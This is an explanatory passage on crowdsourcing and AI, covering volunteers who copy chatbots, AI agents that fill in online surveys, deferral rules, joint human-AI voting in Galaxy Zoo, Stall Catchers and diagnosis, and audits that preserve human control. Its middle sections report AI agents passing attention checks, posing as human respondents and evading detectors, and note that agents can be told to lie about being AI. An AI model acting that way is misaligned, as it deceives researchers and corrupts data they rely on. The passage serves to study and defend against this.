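Volunteers who look at the same photograph already make some of the same errors, and if several of them ask the same chatbot, they also share all of its errors. Suppose some of the seven volunteers copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, while the others judge for themselves and are also right 80% of the time.

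| Volunteers who copy the chatbot | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 88.1% |
| 4 or more | 80% |

With four copiers, the chatbot's answer always wins. The other three volunteers could be perfect without changing a single result.

Gold-standard items don't reveal that volunteers are copying the chatbot. If the chatbot has the same sensitivity and specificity as the volunteers in the earthquake example, anyone who copies it gets the same rating as an honest volunteer. SWAP then treats three copied "safe" votes as independent evidence and lowers the probability of danger to 0.003, when it should be about 0.05 because the votes contain only one judgment. If every volunteer copied the chatbot, the first three votes would label 400 of the 2,000 unsafe buildings "safe", compared with 16 if the volunteers judged independently.

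Dawid and Skene's method could do even worse, because copiers who form a majority would earn the highest ratings. Kashima and colleagues describe later versions that estimate groups of similar workers or the correlations between them. These versions could give less weight to a group that repeatedly makes the same mistakes. But they would have little data to work with if each volunteer judged only a few buildings.

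If most of the seven volunteers copied a chatbot that was right 99% of the time, their majority vote would be more accurate than if all seven had judged independently. But the chatbot would be deciding every case, while the records showed seven human votes.

Copying would also undermine the agency's rule of leaving a building open when neither the volunteers nor its own AI model finds damage. If the volunteers copy their answers from a chatbot that misses the same kinds of damage as the model, their agreement with the model adds little evidence that the building is undamaged.

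### How many crowd workers use AI

Most of the evidence on crowd workers' use of language models comes from surveys and writing tasks, and it varies greatly by platform. According to a 2023 estimate, 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when summarising texts. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that reported use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work.

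Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the person copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text as often as there were open questions, or admitted it. Of the 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, 8% met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small and the team could not confirm any individual case, but the gap is too wide to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

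The suspected AI users' answers were correlated, which is what makes copying dangerous. When the survey asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist, and that group most often chose someone they knew, such as a relative or friend. On how drone operators should treat personal data, the suspected AI answers each covered more themes but were more alike. Only 11.1% of them included a request to delete the data, compared with 29.6% of the other answers. A researcher who counted the suspected AI answers as public opinion would have underestimated how many people want deletion.

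The effect depends on what people use the chatbot for. People who form a view and ask it only to correct their grammar still supply a judgment, unlike people who ask it what to think. Xu and Malkin could not tell these uses apart, so their figures don't show how many participants let the chatbot judge for them.

Researchers who collect free-text answers from crowds often miss the ones written by language models or don't know what to do about them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had noticed some written by language models. Among the most experienced, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that some of the others had overlooked them. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents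 admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey itself.

### AI agents that answer surveys on their own

An AI agent can also complete an entire survey on its own. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built what he called "an autonomous synthetic respondent", according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models passed nearly all of the attention checks in Westwood's experiments. Attention checks are questions that catch people who aren't reading, for example by telling them to select a particular option.

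Westwood showed what agents can do, while *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (April 2026) examined how many are taking part. The study recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and looked for signs of automation. It detected agents in 11–16% of Mechanical Turk responses and in 1% or less of those from every other platform. Most of the detected responses were poor, like those of the simple scripted bots that have existed for years. But when the researchers gave the survey to three chatbots, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

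These figures don't contradict Xu and Malkin's 83.7%, because they count software that fills in a survey on its own, while Xu and Malkin mainly counted people who pasted in text from a chatbot.

One reason to be careful with the low numbers is that Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and made the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the agents were four commercial products and one that Prolific had built, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector catches agents designed to evade it. Westwood declined an invitation to take part in the study and objected that outside researchers can't test the detector. CloudResearch, another company that recruits survey participants, has reported a similarly low rate, though both companies can count only the agents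 they detect. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, says that fully autonomous agents make up less than 0.1% of CloudResearch's traffic, but that a handful are very sophisticated.

### How well the defences hold

The easiest defence is to ask people not to use AI. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin explained to participants why real opinions mattered and asked them to agree to work without AI. The number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none, which is encouraging but too small a change to rule out chance. Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo, bans chatbot help.

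Technical barriers to AI use can make crowd workers' answers worse. Xu and Malkin reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk by blocking copying and pasting, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model. Some seem to have disabled the code that enforced the block. The block also couldn't make people think about the questions, and another 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

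Fast completion is also a poor guide to who used AI. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers listed unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, the suspected AI users typically took about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference could be due to chance. A simple comprehension question was more useful than expected. Only 67.4% of the suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though every chatbot the team tried could answer it. The suspected users may have asked a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions at random.

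Some commercial agents currently reveal that they are AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked the browser agents of three companies to fill in the survey, 90 times each. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent nearly always admitted to being AI when asked in the survey. Google's Gemini never completed it. When the survey asked people to avoid AI, Claude completed none of its 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. Claude completed 35 of its 60 attempts at the versions without that request. These protections depend on how the companies have trained their agents, and a user could instruct an agent to lie or build one without them.

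AI use is hardest to detect from survey answers alone when an agent poses as a particular person throughout the survey, which is also the case that matters most. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detectors on three kinds of AI use. The detectors could recognise answers that a model had written in full and, less reliably, human answers that a model had revised. They did little better than guessing on agents. A method that looks for behavioural patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even this method would miss many agents or mistake many people for agents.

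A check can also use a task that is easy for people but hard for software. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) presents a number hidden in a moving image. In an online survey of 182 managers, 181 read it correctly, and the check took about 11 seconds on average. Such a test can show that a person was present when the number appeared, but not that the same person answered the remaining questions without help. It will also fail once software can read the image, as happened with tests that used distorted text.

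The earthquake agency would have a harder time than the survey researchers, because its volunteers click on photographs, and someone who shows a photograph to a chatbot and then clicks "unsafe" leaves no pasted text. But unpaid volunteers gain nothing by finishing sooner. The agency's best protection may be the gold-standard items. Besides counting each volunteer's mistakes on them, it could run the items through popular chatbots and look for volunteers who repeatedly make the same mistakes as the chatbots. This would require items that chatbots get wrong and people get right, which will become harder to find as the models improve.

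### Pay and working conditions

Crowd platforms were receiving poor work long before chatbots. In one of the first studies of Mechanical Turk, from 2008, almost half of the responses were uninformative. Workers on the platform typically earned a few cents per task, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Krystal Kauffman began working there full-time in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she rejects the argument that workers freely chose low pay and says she had "no meaningful choice". Others who relied on the work included single parents, carers and people with disabilities.

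These conditions affect workers' judgments as well as how fairly they are treated. On many platforms, the requester can refuse to pay for an answer, and workers need a high approval rate to get further tasks. A worker who sees something unusual in an image has a reason not to report it, because an answer that differs from everyone else's may look like a mistake. Payment per task also rewards workers for spending as little time as possible on each one. Both pressures encourage workers to give the expected answer, which a chatbot can supply in seconds.

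Higher pay alone may not help. Kashima and colleagues cite research in which larger rewards increased the amount of work people did but not necessarily its quality. Xu and Malkin paid the same rate on both platforms, $1.25 for five minutes, and still found ten times as much suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk. How a platform recruits, checks and treats its workers may therefore matter more than how much a single task pays. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered an experiment with about 3,000 online workers, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. It runs until the end of 2026 and should give better evidence on the economic causes.

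The design of the work also affects workers' behavior. Kashima and colleagues report that making tasks less repetitive, or giving people fewer at a time, reduced cheating, and that short breaks for games or cartoons kept people working without lowering quality. The earthquake agency could therefore limit how many photographs a volunteer sees in one sitting.

Cheap answers can also cost more in the end, because the price of each usable answer rises when most are unusable. The 2026 study of ten platforms found that differences in quality between human participants mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers. Platforms that recruit their own participants did better than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), put the cost of a respondent who met a strict quality standard at $8.26 on platforms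 that recruit their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific is a platform of the first kind, so buyers should check the comparison independently.

Attempts to punish AI use can make conditions worse for honest workers. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers, 17 had rejected submissions and seven had withheld payment. Besides speed, the most common signs they relied on were an AI-like style and unusually fluent or generic text. Some people write that way without AI, and workers who lose pay for writing well have little incentive to take care the next time.

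Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk in July 2026 and then announced that it would close the service on September 30. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, AI companies now tend to use specialised suppliers that employ vetted experts for difficult cases. Experts may make fewer mistakes, but a small group with similar training may be more likely to make the same ones. A designer who replaces a large crowd with a few specialists still has to check whether the specialists' errors are independent.

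### What AI did to the research field

The Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing (HCOMP) is the main academic meeting on these methods. Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025), in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, reviewed all 250 research articles from its meetings between 2013 and 2024. At first, researchers worked mainly on running a crowd, including quality control, aggregation, incentives and the division of tasks. From about 2018, they turned towards fairness, explanations of AI decisions, and how people and AI make decisions together. The words "crowd" and "worker" stopped appearing together in titles and abstracts in 2023.

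The change began well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so chatbots can't have started it. To see whether it was sudden, Oppenlaender and colleagues converted the titles into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how far the average moved each year. They found that it moved gradually. They concluded that the field had entered what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a crisis, in which researchers doubt its basic assumptions, but had not yet replaced those assumptions in a revolution. The measurement is rough because the conference publishes only about 21 articles a year and titles contain little information about a paper's methods.

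The assumption most in doubt is that data from people has special value. Oppenlaender and colleagues suggest that human work may have to shift from producing data to verifying and overseeing AI output. This oversight could give people more control than labelling images did, if their objections can change the result. But checkers need independent judgment as much as labellers do. If they consult the same model that produced the answer, or one with similar faults, they will tend to approve its mistakes.

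## Dividing cases between people and AI models

A crowd that judges every case spends most of its time on easy ones. If a model can settle those reliably, people can concentrate on the rest. One way to arrange this is deferral, a rule by which the model passes a case to people instead of deciding it. Another is active learning, in which people label the cases that will improve the model most. In joint voting, people and the model vote on the same cases instead of dividing them.

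### When the model should pass a case on

A deferral rule compares the model's expected error with that of the people who could take over. The model should pass on case *x* if

e_M(*x*) > e_H(*x*) + *c*

Here e_M(*x*) is the chance that the model is wrong about the case, e_H(*x*) is the chance that people would be wrong about it, and *c* is the cost of their time, measured in the same units as errors.

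To compare time with errors, someone has to decide how much time a correct answer is worth. Suppose the earthquake agency would spend up to an hour of an engineer's time to avoid one wrong verdict. A three-minute review then counts as 3/60, or 0.05, of a wrong verdict. If engineers misjudge 5% of buildings of a certain kind, the model should hand over any such building where its chance of error is above 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10. An engineer would therefore review a building that the model judges with 85% confidence, and the model would decide one that it judges with 92% confidence.

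If the agency considers a missed danger 20 times as bad as a wrongful closure, it should multiply the chance of a missed danger by 20 on both sides of the comparison. An engineer might then review a building that the model calls safe with 98% confidence, while a building that it calls unsafe with 92% confidence is closed automatically.

The cost *c* also varies. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats one expert with a constant cost as a special case of a broader problem, in which the system chooses among several experts and the cost can depend on the input. A volunteer's hour costs the agency less than an engineer's, and an engineer's time becomes more valuable when the queue is long.

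The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that when its confidence is 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose its confidence is 95% on brick buildings, but it is right about only 80% of them. The rule uses an expected error of 0.05 and leaves these buildings with the model, even though the true error is 0.20, twice the agency's limit. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) approaches this problem by training the model on all cases as usual, then separately calibrating an estimate of how wrong it is likely to be on each one.

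A deployed system may get little information to correct its confidence. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to experts with limited time, where human feedback arrives late and covers only selected cases. If the earthquake agency's engineers review only the buildings the model passes to them, the agency learns nothing about the model's accuracy on the rest.

Deferring some cases to people can help even when the model is better overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by fact-checking 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence up to 50 times. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human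 raters.

The team then used the human verdicts for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. Giving the raters search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%. The gain may be smaller on new sentences, because the team chose a threshold that worked particularly well on this set. People were also less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the full set, so a designer who used their average accuracy in the formula would send them too many cases.

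At 89.3% accuracy, about 205 errors remained. By subtraction, about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences where the AI was confident and the rule kept its answer. Better human raters could not have corrected those errors, because the rule did not use human answers for those sentences.

### The combined test on Galaxy Zoo

Beck and colleagues replayed old Galaxy Zoo 2 votes to test SWAP, the method for weighting volunteers' votes, both alone and combined with a machine classifier. The classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used five measurements of each galaxy, such as how concentrated its light is, while the volunteers had looked at pictures.

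The classifier started training once volunteers had settled at least 10,000 galaxies, and it trained again every night on a larger set. It could settle galaxies itself only after its test score had changed by less than 1% for three nights in a row. It then settled a galaxy if its estimated probability that the galaxy had features, such as a disk, was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The remaining galaxies stayed available to the volunteers and to the classifier on later nights.

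At first, the volunteers settled every galaxy. The classifier began training on day 8, and by day 12 it had more than 40,000 examples and was ready to use. It processed about 230,000 remaining galaxies and settled over 70,000 of them, so for a while it contributed more than the volunteers. After that, it could settle few others with high confidence, and the volunteers again settled most of the galaxies.

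| | SWAP alone | SWAP with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Days of project time | 92 | 32 |
| Galaxies settled | 226,124 | 210,803 |
| Volunteer votes used | 2,298,772 | 936,887 |
| Agreement with the original labels | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| Featured galaxies correctly identified | 99.0% | 94.0% |

In the combined run, volunteers settled about 112,000 galaxies and the classifier about 98,000. Each settled about a third of all the smooth galaxies, but volunteers settled more than 50% of the featured galaxies, which are more complicated, while the classifier settled only 20%.

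The lower agreement partly reflects errors in the original labels. The classifier labelled 7,060 galaxies as featured that most of the original volunteers had not. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that most did have features, typically disks without obvious spiral arms. They found these errors only by examining galaxies that the classifier had already settled. They recommended that people regularly review a portion of such cases and that an expert check those with strong disagreement.

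### Active learning with Zoobot

Active learning and deferral can select different cases. Suppose the earthquake model is unsure about 500 similar brick houses with the same kind of crack. A deferral rule sends all 500 to people. Active learning might send only 20 and retrain the model on the answers. The model then decides the other 480, so people influence those decisions without making each one themselves.

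Galaxy Zoo now uses a deep-learning model called Zoobot in this way. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe its role in Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn, which collected almost four million classifications between October 2022 and May 2023. The process had four steps:

1. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images, and the team trained Zoobot further on their answers.
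2. For each of 30,676 new images, Zoobot predicted what share of volunteers would say that the galaxy had features or a disk, and how uncertain that prediction was.
3. If Zoobot was 90% confident that the share would be below 20%, the software retired the image, meaning that volunteers no longer saw it. They classified the rest.
4. Every week, the team retrained Zoobot on all the answers so far and ran it again.

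Zoobot retired 77.8% of the second batch early, including 528 images that no volunteer saw. The average number of votes per image fell from at least 40 to 14. The second batch was nearly twice as large as the first and had fewer volunteers, but it took 83 days rather than 109. Volunteers also saw fewer plain, smooth galaxies, which the team expected them to find dull.

The model screened the new images before volunteers saw them, whereas the classifier in the 2018 test was used only after volunteers had finished classifying thousands of galaxies from the same collection.

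Zoobot predicts what volunteers would say about a galaxy, which is not always correct. Distant galaxies look blurred, so people tend to call them smooth, and a model that predicts their answers perfectly will repeat that mistake. Zoobot's uncertainty estimates were about the right size on average, but too large for some questions and too small for others. That check used a later version of Zoobot and included images from its training data, so it may overstate how reliable the estimates are.

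### Models as members of the crowd

In joint voting, a model too weak to replace a crowd can still contribute to one. The project Stall Catchers tested this with models it calls CrowdBots. The project's volunteers watch short clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and mark whether blood is flowing or has stalled. Stall Catchers combines about seven answers per vessel to get a result that researchers can use.

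*Exploring CrowdBots* (Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 900 people entered a competition to automate the task, which produced 55 models, none accurate enough to use alone. But the models varied in sensitivity and in bias towards one answer or the other, much as individual volunteers do, so the team let some of them play.

One bot, GAIA, joined a 24-hour event on 28 April 2021. It classified about two clips a minute and finished fourth on the individual leaderboard. Three bots took part from 6 October 2021 and, in just under a month, each classified every vessel in a dataset that only people had analysed before.

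The team wanted to show that mixed crowds were as good as human ones. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a small study may fail to detect a difference that exists. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin in advance and treat two results as equivalent only if the difference between them, including its statistical uncertainty, lies within that margin. In the April study, groups that included the bot came closer to the answers from an older human-only study than new human-only groups did. The second study used a confidence-interval test, according to Michelucci's slides in *AI Readiness Supplement* (2022). In that study, mixed groups reproduced the earlier crowd's answers at least as well as new human groups did.

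Matching an earlier crowd's answers is a weak test for these bots, because the competition models were trained on labels from the Stall Catchers crowd. Michelucci's slides report a more convincing comparison, in which mixed groups predicted experts' answers best.

Joint voting also changes how much each person's vote counts. If seven equal votes settle a case and three come from bots that agree, one of the four people can complete a majority with the bots, even if the other three disagree.

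### Physicians and language models

The largest test of joint voting comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The data included 40,762 diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for every case.

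The software first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored each diagnosis on each physician's or model's list by dividing that contributor's weight by the diagnosis's rank on the list. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had judged too few cases to be rated individually. The team calculated the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

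Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. A model with a weight of 1.5 lists the clot first and pneumonia third. Pneumonia scores 1 + 1.5/3 = 1.5, and the clot scores 1/2 + 1.5 = 2, so the clot comes first in the joint answer.

Four of the five models did better than the average physician, yet adding one physician's answers improved every model's results, because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30–38% of the cases that a model had missed, and a group of five physicians did so in 55–65%. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis, so wrong answers got fewer votes than right ones.

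This is synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone. The physicians and models never worked together, although Vito Trianni, who coordinated the EU project behind the study, described the approach in CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence* as a team of experts "working together with AI". The researchers combined their separate answers afterwards, which kept the two sets of mistakes independent. They warn that the gain is probably an upper limit for clinical practice, since the platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value.

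Independence is easy to lose when people and models see each other's answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

### Asking a second person only when needed

Joint voting can use less of people's time if the system asks for a second human opinion only when the first person and the model disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hybrid confirmation tree. The person and the model judge the case separately, and their verdict stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the model's answer. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this method takes less human work than a human majority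 vote and is at least as accurate, provided the model is as good as the people.

Berger and colleagues simulated the method on ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, with over 41,000 human decisions. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving a person the model's advice. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the model was right and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the model 71% of the time. But cases that mislead a model often mislead people too, and when the model was wrong and the first person had caught the mistake, the second person rejected the model's answer only 47% of the time.

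If all errors were independent, the method's accuracy would be

*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*p*

where *h* is each person's accuracy and *p* is the model's. The first term is the chance that both people would be right. The second is the chance that exactly one of them would be right and the model agrees with that person. With people and model all at 80%, the result is 89.6%. If the model improves to 98%, the result is 95.4%, which is worse than the model alone. With people at 80%, the method stops improving on the model once the model passes about 94%.

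The method helps keep people in control, because the model can never settle a case unless at least one person independently reaches the same verdict. The drawbacks of this protection grow as the model improves. In the example with a 98% accurate model, errors rise from 2% to 4.6%, and someone has to judge every case.

### Tests with stronger models

The five language models in the physician study are now old, and the 2026 evidence on whether people still add accuracy is mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared rankings of business ventures by people and language models with the ventures' later performance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Combining it with the best human expert lowered the correlation to 0.67, and no pairing of a person with a model showed synergy. The test only averaged separate forecasts,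 so it doesn't rule out gains from people and models working together.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on diagnosis. In 150 invented Polish-language consultations, eight physicians put the reference diagnosis first 57.0% of the time, and five AI systems did so 66.7–82.0% of the time. All five systems missed it in eight cases. In seven of those, every physician given the case missed it too, so a physician's vote could have supplied the right answer in only one of the eight.

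This result is less hopeful than the 30–38% in the earlier study, but the two aren't directly comparable. Zöller and colleagues counted cases that a single model missed, whereas five systems all missed these eight, and only one or two physicians saw each case. The later study also comes from the vendor of Doctorina, which had the highest diagnostic score.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 adaptive bot accounts that had learned to avoid automated detection. The participants' accusations were more often correct, while the AI detectors caught more of the bots. Combining human and AI judgments worked better than using either alone.

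Whether a person's vote helps a group depends on more than their accuracy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows. Before adopting a model, a designer should therefore count how often people and the model are wrong on the same cases.

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals count the cases in which only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, and both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, these shares are 8.0%, 6.0% and 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times as high, so the model is a worse safety check than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

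Counting shared errors requires a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and an audit too small to show whether they do doesn't count as a pass. At the example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### Audit samples and confident mistakes

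Suppose the earthquake agency uses deferral without volunteers. The model decides the 8,000 buildings it is most confident about and passes the other 2,000 to the engineers. If it is right about 98% of the 8,000, 160 buildings get the wrong verdict and no engineer sees them. Good calibration would let the agency estimate how many verdicts are wrong, but not identify which ones.

The engineers review only the cases where the model has low confidence, so they don't see the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. Their experience may even mislead them, because the model flagged every difficult building they review.

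An audit sample is a random selection of automated decisions that people check, regardless of the model's confidence. If the agency audits 400 of the 8,000 buildings, it should find about eight errors. At three minutes per building, the audit takes 20 hours, or just over three hours for each of the six engineers. They should judge the buildings without seeing the model's decisions, and visit some of the buildings in case there is damage that the photographs don't show.

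Eight errors in 400 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 3.9% for the error rate, or roughly 80 to 310 wrong verdicts among the 8,000. The audit could therefore reveal a fall in accuracy to 90%, but probably not a fall to 97%. Also, only the eight errors found in the audit would be corrected. The other 152 or so would remain unless the agency used the results to change the rule, for example by sending all brick buildings to engineers.

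Small audits often miss rare errors. If 20 of the 160 errors are dangerous buildings left open, an audit of one building in 20 will find one of them on average, and none about 36% of the time. The agency should take most of its sample from the buildings the model has cleared, because a mistake there could kill someone.

Galaxy Zoo carried out a much larger check of this kind. Near the end of the Cosmic Dawn project, volunteers on a mobile app looked again at 22,587 galaxies that had not received a full set of classifications, mostly because Zoobot had retired them early. They answered only whether each image contained a gravitational lens. The whole project found 57 lenses that experts accepted with varying confidence, and 21 of them were found only in this second look. A random sample of 400 of these images would probably have contained none of the 21.

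Zoobot may have judged these galaxies correctly. It retired images based on whether volunteers would see features or a disk, and the team had not trained it on the question about rare features. A galaxy can look smooth and still act as a lens. An audit that only checked for features or a disk would have confirmed Zoobot's answers and missed the discoveries. The earthquake agency's auditors should therefore have the same "something else is wrong" button as its volunteers.

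### When the model takes over more cases

Now suppose that an updated model becomes more confident and decides 9,800 buildings, still with 98% accuracy.

| | Model decides 8,000 | Model decides 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings that engineers decide | 2,000 (20%) | 200 (2%) |
| Engineers' time on those decisions | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Wrong verdicts by the model | 160 | 196 |
| Errors expected in an audit of 400 | 8 | 8 |

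The audit gives the same result in both cases, although the engineers' share of the decisions has fallen by 90%. An agency that monitors only the model's accuracy would miss this change, so it should also record the share of cases that people decide.

The number of buildings sent to engineers can fall without anyone deciding that it should. The deferral formula stays the same, but fewer buildings exceed its limit as the model's estimated error falls. If the estimated error for every building falls below the engineers' expected error plus the cost of their time, the formula will send the engineers no buildings.

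To keep control, people therefore need power over the rule that divides the cases, as well as over the cases they receive. Amoei and colleagues recommend that named people be able to pause a clinical model and that they order a new audit after any significant update. In Galaxy Zoo, the researchers set the thresholds for retiring images, and volunteers could classify only the images they received. Fortson, Shanley and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research*, recommend giving participants "real agency over AI deployment decisions, data use, and model evolution". For Galaxy Zoo volunteers, that would mean having a say in which images the model may retire.

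The earthquake agency would also have to protect its audit from cuts. Once the model decides the verdicts for 9,800 buildings, auditing 400 of them takes twice as long as deciding the remaining 200 buildings, and the audit corrects only about eight verdicts. A manager looking for savings could easily cut the audit, which would leave the agency with no regular check on 98% of its decisions.

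## What volunteers and AI models have achieved together in citizen science

Volunteers and AI models have shared the work for years in several citizen-science projects, including Galaxy Zoo. Galaxy Zoo's host platform, Zooniverse, passed one billion classifications by more than three million volunteers in June 2026, according to the University of Minnesota (2026). Volunteers on such projects have made discoveries, but how much they add to what software could do alone varies widely. In one famous case, their apparent advantage came from a programming error.

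### Stall Catchers

In mice used to study Alzheimer's disease, about 2% of the brain's capillaries are blocked, which reduces blood flow in the brain by about 30%. Finding the blockages means looking at every vessel in a scan, which took a laboratory 6 to 12 months per research question. Stall Catchers cut this to one or two months by having volunteers examine the vessels, Michelucci and colleagues reported in 2022. The project had over 45,000 registered participants by then, though only 50 to 100 were active on a given day.

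The crowd's combined answers had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity above 95%. Because blockages are rare, even that specificity allows many false alarms. Among 10,000 vessels, 200 would be blocked, and the crowd would catch about 198 of them. With a specificity of exactly 95%, it would also flag 490 of the 9,800 healthy vessels, so fewer than a third of the 688 flagged vessels would be blocked. The crowd would still save a lot of work, since a technician can recheck 688 vessels much faster than 10,000.

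The project's own account, in OECD's *CrowdBots*, describes testing the crowd on scans that experts had already analysed. The crowd disagreed with the experts more often than the team expected. When the team met the experts to find out why, the experts acknowledged that the crowd had been right in almost every disputed case. The crowd also agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the volunteers were at least as careful as the experts, although reviewing disputed vessels can't reveal mistakes that both groups made.

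The research that followed identified analogues of existing drugs that reduce the blockages in mice and restore their memory. The project estimates that it cut the time for these discoveries from about 20 years to five. The volunteers measured the blockages for Cornell University's research, and Bracko, Vinarcsik and colleagues (2019) listed "Stall Catchers contributors" as co-authors. The results so far are in mice, and a treatment for people would need much more work.

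Software has not replaced the volunteers, although the CrowdBots have voted alongside them. On one day in April 2026, participants annotated more than 16,500 vessels, according to SciStarter's *Citizen Science Month 2026* (2026). But the CrowdBots played in 2021, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models could do. The project hopes for bots that keep learning, so that the system gradually becomes more autonomous.

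### Foldit and Eterna

Foldit's players fold a protein on screen and look for the shape that scores best. After their success with the viral protein, they designed proteins that don't exist in nature. In 2019, researchers reported making 146 of these designs in the laboratory, of which 56 folded into stable structures. Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, note that only a small fraction of Foldit players contribute to the science, and only after extensive training.

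Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence*, class Foldit as an optimisation task, meaning that a mathematical model can score any proposed answer without human input. They contrast it with annotation, such as labelling galaxies, where the answer is whatever the volunteers agree on, and with physical tasks such as birdwatching. They argue that physical tasks may be much harder for machines than optimisation, even though optimisation looks the most demanding of the three. An automatic score makes people's performance easy to measure. It also lets software train on millions of attempts, so any lead people hold on optimisation tasks is unlikely to last.

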